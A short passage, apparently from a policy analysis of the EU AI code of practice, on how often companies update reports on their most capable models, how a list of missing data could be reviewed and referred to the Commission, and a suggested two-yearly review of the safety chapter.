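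Under the code, a company must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed, and it could review the list at the same time. A panel that reports annually would review its list with each edition. If an entry stays on the list through several reviews while the same company still holds the missing data, the authors should refer it to someone who can demand the data, which in the EU is the Commission.

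The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in 2027. The drafters would need to invent little, because they could extend the existing rule on missing facts in incident reports to cover Model Reports.
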